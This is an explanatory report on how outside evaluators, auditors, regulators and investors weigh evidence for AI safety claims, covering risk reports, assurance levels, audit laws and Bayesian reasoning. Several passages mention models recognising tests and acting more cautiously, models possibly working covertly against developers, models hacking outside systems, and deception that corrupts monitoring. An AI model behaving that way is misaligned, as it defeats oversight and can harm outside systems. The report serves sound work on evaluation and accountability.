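# How auditors, reviewers and investors weigh evidence about the safety of AI systems

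## Who judges AI safety claims, and what it means to weigh evidence

AI companies claim that their systems are safe enough to use or release, and people outside the companies must decide whether the evidence supports the claim. In February 2026, the American company Anthropic argued that the risk of its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, received an unredacted copy of the argument and had to agree or disagree.

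METR (2026) agreed, with reservations. It found several of the supporting claims weak and thought the model might have recognised some tests as tests, which would make the results less reliable. It also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Part of its confidence therefore came from events after the release rather than from Anthropic's tests, which readers know only because METR chose to disclose it.

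### The evaluators and what follows from their verdicts

A safety claim is a developer's statement that a system, in a given use, carries no more than a stated level of risk. An evaluator is anyone outside the development team who judges such a claim. Evaluators are needed partly because the general public can't see all the relevant information. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of this information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it shows the information to a few evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

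Reviewers of risk reports, such as METR in the case above, decide whether a developer's written argument supports its conclusion. The developer's terms determine what they can see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but did not. METR has since gained much more access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their findings. Evaluators on the lowest of its three planned tiers of access still need its approval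 to publish.

Even when a reviewer has wide access to evidence, readers of the review may not. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI speeds up the company's own research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. An unfavourable review can embarrass a developer and prompt a revision, but it does not by itself stop a release.

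Auditors check whether a company's controls work as the company claims. The word "audit" has a settled meaning in accounting but not in AI. Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. That November, OpenAI signed agreements with four "embedded assessors", METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that each firm is allowed to see the model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems that its task requires. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

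Critics find this too narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

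Rating panels compare companies and publish grades, working largely from public documents and what the companies tell them. Answering a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI named the government institutes and private organisations it had worked with on outside tests, and wrote that assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. A panel member learns from this answer that outside tests took place, but very little about how thorough they were. The grades have no legal force, though they may affect a company's reputation.

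Regulators can attach legal consequences to a verdict only where a law gives them the power. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 gave them no such power. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), Trump asked companies to submit their most powerful models for government tests up to 30 days before release (an earlier draft had allowed up to 90), and the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licence or permit. Prosecutors act later, after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that in his view showed a "loss of control".

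Investors decide whether to supply money and at what price, and they rely heavily on what the company discloses. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a Reuters report on Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing. The prospectus contained both a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and a warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Insurers decide whether to cover the harm a system might do, at what premium and with which exclusions. Investors and insurers can both lose money if they accept a false claim, while a reviewer or rating panel mainly risks its reputation.

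### Safety cases and the evidence in them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. It gives an evaluator more to examine than a bare claim of safety does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes this kind of argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues ends its developers did not intend. The argument consists of eight numbered claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they conceal. The third is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Others concern whether safeguards would limit the harm if misalignment did occur.

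The third claim rests on four narrower ones, which draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how Anthropic trained these particular models, and tests of their behaviour. Hidden misalignment is "unlikely" according to two of the four and only "somewhat unlikely" according to the other two, yet Anthropic concludes that it is "very unlikely". This inference is reasonable if the four lines of support are largely independent, but much weaker if one unnoticed flaw could undermine several of them at once. An evaluator therefore has to judge how the evidence combines as well as how good each piece is.

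Evidence about AI safety comes in five main kinds. The developer's own tests are usually the most plentiful. The developer knows the model best but also has the most to gain from a good result. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes on AI risk, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

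Outside tests are meant to correct for this. OpenAI supplemented its own evaluations of GPT-5 with external assessments of deception, offensive hacking and planning laboratory work, among other things. How much such tests can find depends on the time allowed. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five days for the Astra model but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), and it narrowed the scope of its assessment.

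Test awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make its behaviour unrepresentative in both kinds of test. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, Krywko reports, but the models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that results are hard to extend beyond the settings of the test, but that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current models are not gaming their tasks to pursue very long-term goals.

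Safeguards are a different sort of evidence because they affect what happens if the model misbehaves. They include monitoring, restricted computing environments and training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Evidence about company process covers who reviews a release and what happens to objections from staff. A *New York Times* investigation that Basu cites provides unfavourable evidence of this kind. It found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The last kind of evidence is the model's record in use, which helped to persuade METR about Opus 4.6. However, an unreleased model has no public record, and a few weeks without incident reveal little about an event that would be rare anyway.

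### Stated and revealed weights

The five kinds of evidence rarely all support the same verdict, so evaluators have to weigh one against another. A criterion is a feature of the evidence or the developer that an evaluator says affects her verdict. Its stated weight is how important she says it is. Its revealed weight is how much her verdict changes when that criterion changes and everything else stays fixed. The weighting gap is the difference between the two weights.

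Suppose a reviewer compares two developers on three criteria. She says outside tests matter most to her, then safeguards, then company process, and she gives them weights that add up to one. The developers' files merit the following scores out of ten.

| Criterion | Stated weight | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Safeguards | 0.3 | 6 | 6 |
| Company process | 0.2 | 3 | 9 |

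Her own weights would give Developer A a score of 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.4 and Developer B a score of 5.6. But after reading both files, she rates her overall confidence at 4.9 for A and 7.1 for B, so she favors B even though her weights favor A.

The reversal constrains her revealed weights but does not determine them. Developers A and B score equally on safeguards, A leads by four points on outside tests, and B leads by six on process. If she is adding up weighted scores, she can prefer B only if process carries more than two-thirds of the weight of outside tests, rather than the two-fifths she had stated.

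To find her actual weights, someone has to change one criterion at a time. Suppose she sees B's file again with the process score cut from 9 to 3, and her rating falls from 7.1 to 4.1. A drop of three points over six steps gives process a revealed weight of 0.5. Suppose that raising B's outside test score from 4 to 8 instead lifts her rating only to 7.9, which gives outside tests a revealed weight of 0.2. If safeguards come out at 0.3, as she said, the weighting gap is +0.3 for outside tests, zero for safeguards and −0.3 for company process, so she gives process much more weight than she says and outside tests much less.

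Such a gap may have causes other than carelessness. She may believe that a well-run company reports its test results more honestly, so process affects how far she trusts everything else in the file. She may treat a process score of 3 as disqualifying, which fixed weights cannot express. Or her verdicts may be sound and her account of them wrong. In each case, a developer that relies on her stated priorities will spend its effort in the wrong place.

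The example involves separate questions that disputes about AI evaluation often treat as one. One is which criteria count at all. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. Another question is how much each criterion counts, and the weighting gap arises from this question.

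Reviewers must also decide how much evidence is enough. METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but judged the evidence in the company's report inadequate to establish it. The amount needed can also depend on what the evidence is for. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from that summer's models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

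The passing score the reviewer sets determines whether her weighting gap matters in practice. If she requires a 6, developer A passes and B fails under her stated weights, but the results are reversed under her actual ratings. If she requires a 4, both developers pass either way, and if she requires an 8, both fail.

### The White House accord and the December deadline

Until recently a developer could choose whether to have an outside evaluator, but six companies have now promised to have one. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reproduces the wording of the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, and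 to empower an internal team to make sure the monitoring works. It is also to engage an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An independent board committee is to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, an internet policy research centre, argued in NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks.

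The accord had no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" and announce a process for putting internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

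The September and December texts describe different jobs for auditors. An auditor who assesses whether controls operate as intended could give a company a clean report even if the controls are too weak for the risk, whereas one who monitors model safety would have to assess the risk itself. The timing is also awkward, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards for the controls they are supposed to check. Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

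OpenAI has said its four embedded assessors support its commitments under the accord. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds this plausible, which suggests that the accord demands little. His *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) also concludes that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September.

Each company hires, and presumably pays, its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories named no common auditor or testing method, and agreed only to meet regularly to work out standards. Until those standards exist, the auditors they hire this month will have to decide for themselves which evidence to ask for, how to weigh it and how much to require.

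## What evaluators say they require: published criteria, interviews and surveys

The auditors whom the accord's signatories hire this month can draw on a good deal of published work by researchers, lawmakers and standard-setters about who should assess AI companies, how much access assessors need and what they should report. Very little of this work settles which evidence should count most or how much evidence is enough.

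### Assurance levels for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems. The paper's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which are three of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. It is therefore the closest the field has to a joint statement by evaluators, although not every author endorses every claim.

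They want auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information, and to judge the company as a whole. An accurate, favourable finding about a company's main product can still mislead if the company runs a riskier model internally, or if thieves could copy the product's model weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and run the model without its safeguards.

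Because audits differ in depth, Brundage and colleagues sort them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, queried from outside, and a little internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment |
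| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some inner workings of key systems, safety cases, decision records, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, any process or decision, internal safety communications | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of computing, with inspections at short notice | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

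They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. They count an early METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at AAL-1. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic now goes well beyond that, but it excludes model architecture and so seems to fall short of AAL-3.

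An assurance level is a measure of how far readers can trust an auditor's finding, not of how safe the system is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The level also doesn't establish how good the finding must be before anyone should call the system safe.

Brundage and colleagues say each audit should apply predefined criteria for what counts as sufficient evidence. They report that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of criteria exists, and they do not supply one. They also insist that auditors stay free to choose their own metrics and standards of success, which makes verdicts harder to compare. They partly address this through preregistration, in which an auditor records the questions, metrics and success criteria before seeing any results. This stops an auditor from changing the criteria afterwards, but two auditors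 could still preregister different ones.

The paper gives some guidance on weight. Auditors should draw adverse inferences if a company refuses access without adequate justification. Evidence about governance also helps auditors weigh other evidence, because knowing who wrote a document, and under what incentives, helps them decide how far to trust it. This advice could justify a weighting gap like that of the reviewer who preferred Developer B.

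### The accountants' test

Two standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board require the practitioner to obtain "sufficient appropriate" evidence. ISA 500 covers evidence in audits of financial statements, and ISAE 3000 covers assurance on other subjects, such as a company's internal controls. AI auditors are likely to borrow this general test from financial auditors.

Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and an auditor needs more when the risk of a serious misstatement is higher. Appropriateness is the quality of evidence, which consists of its relevance to the claim in question and its reliability. Reliability depends on where the evidence came from and how the auditor got it. ISA 500 offers rules of thumb for judging reliability, which have exceptions and assign no numbers. Evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from an independent source outside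 the company, when the auditor obtains it directly rather than by inference, and when it is a document rather than an oral statement.

Auditors need less evidence when its quality is better, but under ISA 500 more evidence may not make up for poor quality. This also applies to AI tests. If a model detects that it is being tested, running the test ten thousand more times produces more evidence with the same flaw. A developer with many internal results could therefore still fail to meet an auditor's requirements.

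Both standards leave it to professional judgement how much evidence is enough. ISAE 3000 distinguishes two levels of confidence. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to state a positive conclusion. Limited assurance takes less work, and the practitioner reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the claim is wrong. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for AAL-1 in the limited form: in three weeks of testing, the auditor found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

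Accountants also have a detailed accounting framework to check a company's accounts against, and they set a materiality threshold, the size of error that would matter to someone relying on the accounts. ISAE 3000 requires practitioners to check that the criteria for an engagement are suitable, which includes being complete and neutral. A company's own safety policy may fail that check because the company chose which risks to include and set the thresholds. Brundage and colleagues note that for AI there is no consensus even on how large a change in a system should trigger a new certification.

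### What laws and bills require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test models that could cause large-scale harm, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Signatories must also define their own levels of risk and justify where they draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

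California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, rely mainly on disclosure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that developers must assess their own risks and publish how they manage them. Under SB 53, large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and report how much outside evaluators were involved with a new model, but they don't have to hire any. Accounts of the New York law conflict. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that developers there need a single independent audit when they first become large enough to qualify, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) treats Illinois as the only state that requires an audit.

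Illinois' SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to Levi and colleagues, the auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The audit covers the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the Act. The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and, if not, explain each deviation. A developer that fails to get the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations.

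The audit tests whether a developer complies with standards that are largely its own. Each developer publishes a framework with its own thresholds for recognising a dangerous capability and its own safeguards. The version of the bill that the Illinois General Assembly printed before final passage listed further topics for the framework to address, including the security of unreleased model weights and the risk of models circumventing oversight. It did not set levels of protection for these topics, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass an honest audit.

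The reference to generally accepted auditing standards helps only a little. In American accounting, these standards also require sufficient appropriate evidence, but an auditor applying them needs criteria to audit against, which the AI field lacks. A representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, similarly objected in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work.

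His reply addresses whether qualified auditors exist, but not whether two of them would reach the same verdict on the same evidence. TechNet's objection deserves some suspicion because it represents companies that may prefer to avoid audits, but Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, describe the same gap.

A draft federal bill from June 2026 would have outsiders judge safety more directly. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license and oversee "independent verification organizations". IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* adds that large developers would undergo audits twice a year, and that the verifiers would get a liability shield. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, which argues for this model, describes the verifiers' job as testing the AI systems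 themselves to confirm that they pose no threat of catastrophic harm.

Whether an AI system's risk is acceptable is a much harder question than whether its developer followed its own policy. Where evaluators draw the line matters more when their assessment has greater consequences, and those consequences vary between proposals. Fathom reports that attorneys general could seek a court injunction under the federal draft, that Anthropic has proposed letting the government block or deter deployment of a model after a bad assessment, and that OpenAI would give the government only an advisory role.

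A bill before the New York State Legislature would have a state office accredit verifiers and specify how much access developers must give them. California legislators announced in June that they were amending two bills to set standards for third-party assessments, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).

Lawmakers have reasons to leave open what evidence they require. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that building tests that reliably measure what assessors intend is notoriously difficult, and that people disagree about which risks matter and how they would arise. A detailed standard written today could write bad tests into law. But vague rules make results hard to compare. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues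 for a shared base that would make results comparable across evaluators, while conceding that no institution has yet done frontier evaluation at scale.

The table compares the documents on criteria, weights and pass marks. It includes the White House accord because its auditors start first.

| Document | Names criteria? | Ranks or weights them? | Sets a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Yes: risks to cover, access, methods, independence | No weights | No; the levels grade confidence in the audit |
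| ISA 500 and ISAE 3000 | Yes: quantity, relevance and reliability of evidence | Rough ranking by source | Left to professional judgement |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for evaluations and evaluators | No | Developer proposes and justifies it |
| California SB 53 | Topics to disclose | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Topics to disclose | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Duties in the Act and the developer's own framework | No | "Substantially complied" |
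| Federal draft, June 2026 | No threat of catastrophic harm, according to Fathom | None in published summaries | None in published summaries |
| White House accord | Controls "operating as intended" | No | No |

Rating panels are the main exception, since the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI publish rubrics for turning evidence into grades.

### Whether strength can offset weakness

Even a complete list of criteria and weights does not specify how an evaluator combines them. Some rules are compensatory, meaning the evaluator adds up weighted scores, so strength on one criterion can offset weakness on another. Other rules set a minimum for every criterion, and a developer that misses one fails regardless of its other scores.

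The choice of rule can decide which developer passes. In the earlier example, a compensatory rule with the reviewer's stated weights and a pass mark of 6 passes Developer A and fails Developer B. A rule that requires at least 4 on every criterion fails A, which scored 3 on company process, and passes B, whose lowest score was 4 on outside tests.

In safety arguments, strength on one criterion can sometimes, but not always, compensate for weakness on another. In the case of stolen weights that Brundage and colleagues describe, good security around the public product does not offset poor security around the weights, so it makes sense to set a minimum for each. They also point out that strong controls around a model can keep risk low even if the model alone has worrying abilities and tendencies.

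A sensible evaluator might therefore average some criteria and set minimums on others. ISA 500 treats the quantity and quality of evidence in roughly this way. The phrase "substantially complied" in the Illinois Act could support either approach. An auditor might pass a company with ten small deviations because the rest of its work is good, or fail it for one deviation on a duty she considers essential.

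### What evaluation reports disclose

In AI, readers often cannot find out where evidence came from, although the accounting rules on reliability assume that they can. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares what researchers recommend that evaluation reports disclose with what the reports contain. It scores 25 research papers and 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025 on nine components. Each component gets 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is minimal and 2 if it is thorough or, in the research papers, a central argument.

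The need to state the assumptions behind a test was a central argument in 23 of the 25 papers, but only 12 of the 20 reports stated any. Seven reports specified what access and resources the evaluators had. Only three covered how the company chose its evaluators, conflicts of interest or contract terms, and these mostly described the people hired for human comparison tests rather than the evaluators. The average score was 1.25 for the scope of the evaluation and 0.15 for the integrity of the process. No report explicitly stated when its findings would become out of date.

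These scores measure disclosure, not quality. A report that stated and justified its lack of outside review could get full marks for that component. Still, an evaluator who would discount a test if the developer hand-picked the testers usually cannot tell whether it did. Official guidance does little to help. Of the 21 governance frameworks that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for reporting on the integrity of the process and two called for reporting on access. One of those two scores is based partly on a draft of the EU Code rather than the final text.

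As a remedy, they proposed the "audit card", a structured summary of who did an evaluation, what they tested and how, what access they had, who chose and paid them, and who checked the work. They also interviewed ten experts from companies, nonprofits and government. Three said that people judge evaluators' quality and trustworthiness mostly informally, through impressions of their work and reputation. Policymakers have little time and often limited technical knowledge, so they tend to read evaluation reports only at a high level. Reputation may therefore strongly influence verdicts, although the laws above mention it at most indirectly, as in Illinois' requirement of demonstrated competence.

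### What practitioners say gives them confidence

The best interviews about how people judge safety cases come from other branches of engineering. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. They invited 29 people from their own professional networks, of whom 25 responded, 21 qualified and 19 took part. The participants' most common fields were cars, aviation, defence and rail, and they averaged 16 years of experience in systems assurance. Sixteen had reviewed cases and 14 had written them, but only eight had worked as auditors, so many knew the work from the developer's side.

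One interviewer asked everyone the same set of questions, plus follow-up questions based on their answers. Two analysts then independently labelled each passage of the transcripts by topic. They agreed on 57% of the detailed labels before discussing them and 97% afterwards. The 97% reflects how well the two could settle their differences, but a third analyst might have labelled the passages differently.

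All 19 participants had used review by peers or independent experts to gain confidence in a case. Twelve had used defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in the argument, and nine had used checklists. One participant's organisation had produced safety cases for each release of its product. When it first looked for defeaters, it found around 25 problems it had missed, about a dozen of which were hard to fix.

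The participants saw limits in each method. None of them could say when to stop looking for defeaters. One thought colleagues relied too much on peer review. Five described a stricter kind of review, in which the reviewer checks whether each step's premises support its conclusion. Checklists often served to confirm that a case covered the expected topics, not that its argument was sound.

Thirteen of the 19 had a negative opinion of numerical confidence scores, which combine judgements about each part of a case into an overall figure. They doubted that the methods work, and thought that a single number hides too much. Some said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". Some worried about defending a figure to a regulator. Others pointed out that two analysts could enter quite different inputs. Still others did not know whether a result such as 0.82 would be good enough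 to deploy a system.

Only two participants had used such a method on a real system, and 11 of the 13 critics knew of the methods but had never applied them. The critics' distrust is therefore weak evidence that the methods fail. But it makes a weighting gap harder to measure, because people who refuse to put numbers on their confidence will seldom state weights that can be compared with their verdicts.

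Twelve participants mentioned defeaters, which shows that more of them had used defeaters than checklists, but not that they found defeaters more persuasive. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, which may also have favoured techniques popular in their circle. Only six participants said they had used the results of a confidence assessment to support a decision to deploy, while 14 had used them to communicate with managers, customers or others with an interest in the system.

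One small study is closer to AI evaluation. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked four practitioners to think aloud while they reviewed records of tests on an AI shopping assistant. Each session lasted about an hour. All four practitioners worked on responsible AI or AI evaluation in e-commerce, so they were not outside reviewers of frontier models.

All four evaluators first established how often, where and how badly the assistant had failed, but then their priorities differed. One looked at the most common type of failure and asked whether the model itself or a missing filter was to blame. Another put privacy, fairness and policy failures first because her team would have to escalate them however rare they were. A third turned to tests that varied the user's demographic group and to failures labelled "safety", and wanted to know who had done the testing.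 The fourth considered severity before frequency.

Park and colleagues attribute these differences to the participants' roles and their teams' rules for escalating problems. This explanation is plausible, but a study of four people can only suggest it. If it is right, two competent evaluators can weigh the same evidence differently because they answer to different people. Despite their differences, the practitioners all wanted to know what the tests had covered and whether someone could repeat a successful attack after the developer had fixed the problem.

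Larger surveys of AI experts have mostly asked what companies should do rather than what evidence would convince the respondent. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues sent 50 statements about good practice to 92 experts and received 51 responses. On average, respondents agreed with every statement, and 98% agreed that leading laboratories should commission third-party audits. The same share endorsed risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, restrictions on use, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Respondents did not have to choose between practices, so the survey reveals almost nothing about which they would give up first. To find out how much weight evaluators say they give each criterion, a survey would have to make them choose, for example by asking them to divide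 100 points among the criteria.

### How far people can report their own weights

Even a forced choice would show only what evaluators believe about their own judgement. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. About 40% preferred the far-right pair and 12% the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

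Another experiment in the paper is closer to what evaluators do. Participants read a file about a job applicant and rated her on several qualities. The experimenters varied details such as her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. Participants then said how much each detail had influenced their ratings. Their answers mostly did not match the real effects, but closely matched those of people who had never seen the file and were only guessing how such details might affect a judgement. For ratings of her intelligence, however, participants correctly reported the influence of her academic record.

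Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements with plausible theories about what usually influences a judgement, and are right when the theory happens to be right. An AI evaluator who says outside tests matter most to her could be doing the same. All the published guidance presents independent evidence as valuable, so she would probably give that answer whether or not outside tests had the most influence on her verdicts.

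Critics accepted parts of this but disputed its scope. In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that participants in such experiments usually see only one version of the materials. The experimenter can compare groups and calculate the effect of spilled coffee, but a participant who read only one file has nothing to compare it with. They thought researchers should ask when people can report accurately on their judgements instead of whether they can. The objection matters here because an evaluator who reviews many cases has far more chance to notice what sways her than someone who rates one applicant.

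Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned the stockings experiment in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014). Shoppers may have inspected the pairs from left to right, switching to each new pair if it seemed no worse than the one before. Position would then have affected the order of inspection, but shoppers would have chosen by comparing the pairs, so those who denied choosing by position would have been telling the truth.

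An experiment that Park and colleagues ran alongside their interviews suggests that people can be only partly aware of what influences their judgments. They had 71 students test the shopping assistant with and without help from AI agents, which suggested attacks, flagged failures and drafted reports. The students rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical in severity with help, compared with 14% without it. Some of this gap may reflect worse failures, because the agents also suggested better attacks. But the students' severity ratings matched the flagging agent's on 81% of the exchanges it flagged, and they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unedited. A few students recognised the influence, with six saying that the suggested attacks had anchored their own ideas and one admitting to spending little time thinking about the reports.

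The accuracy of evaluators' answers also depends on how researchers question them. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to as they work, but have to infer an answer when asked later why they made a decision. By that standard, the four practitioners who thought aloud gave better evidence of what they looked at first than Diemert's participants could give of what had made them confident in past cases. But even when an evaluator accurately reports that she checked severity first, researchers can't tell from that how much a different severity would have changed her verdict.

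## How much a piece of evidence should count: the theory

Even if researchers knew exactly how an evaluator weighs evidence, they would need a standard to judge whether her weights are right. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that determines how much a piece of evidence should change her confidence in a claim. It does not determine how confident she should be before seeing the evidence, or how confident she must be to approve a system.

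### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% means even odds, or 1 to 1, and 90% means 9 to 1. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence supports the claim if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and does neither if the ratio is exactly 1.

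Suppose an evaluator is testing whether a model lacks a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network without help. A model that lacks the capability fails the test with probability 0.95, passing occasionally by luck. A model that has the capability fails with probability 0.40, perhaps because the testers gave it poor tools or instructions. If the model fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4. An evaluator who started at even odds should now be at 2.4 to 1, a probability of about 70% that the model lacks the capability.

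She cannot weigh the result from the 0.95 alone. If capable models also failed 95% of the time, the ratio would be 1 and the test would be useless. To estimate how often capable models fail, testers need a reference model that certainly has the capability, which Kaur (2026) calls a positive control in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them.

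A success on the same test would count for much more than a failure. Models with the capability succeed with probability 0.60 and models without it with probability 0.05, so a success is 12 times as probable if the model has the capability. A failure is only about 2.4 times as probable if the model lacks it, so one success offsets almost three failures. An evaluator who gives "outside tests" a single fixed weight, as the reviewer of Developers A and B did, cannot account for this difference.

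Adding up weighted scores can still agree with Bayes' rule if each score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio and the pieces of evidence are independent. The likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so their logarithms add. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses the logarithm of the ratio to judge how well a piece of evidence separates a true claim from a false one.

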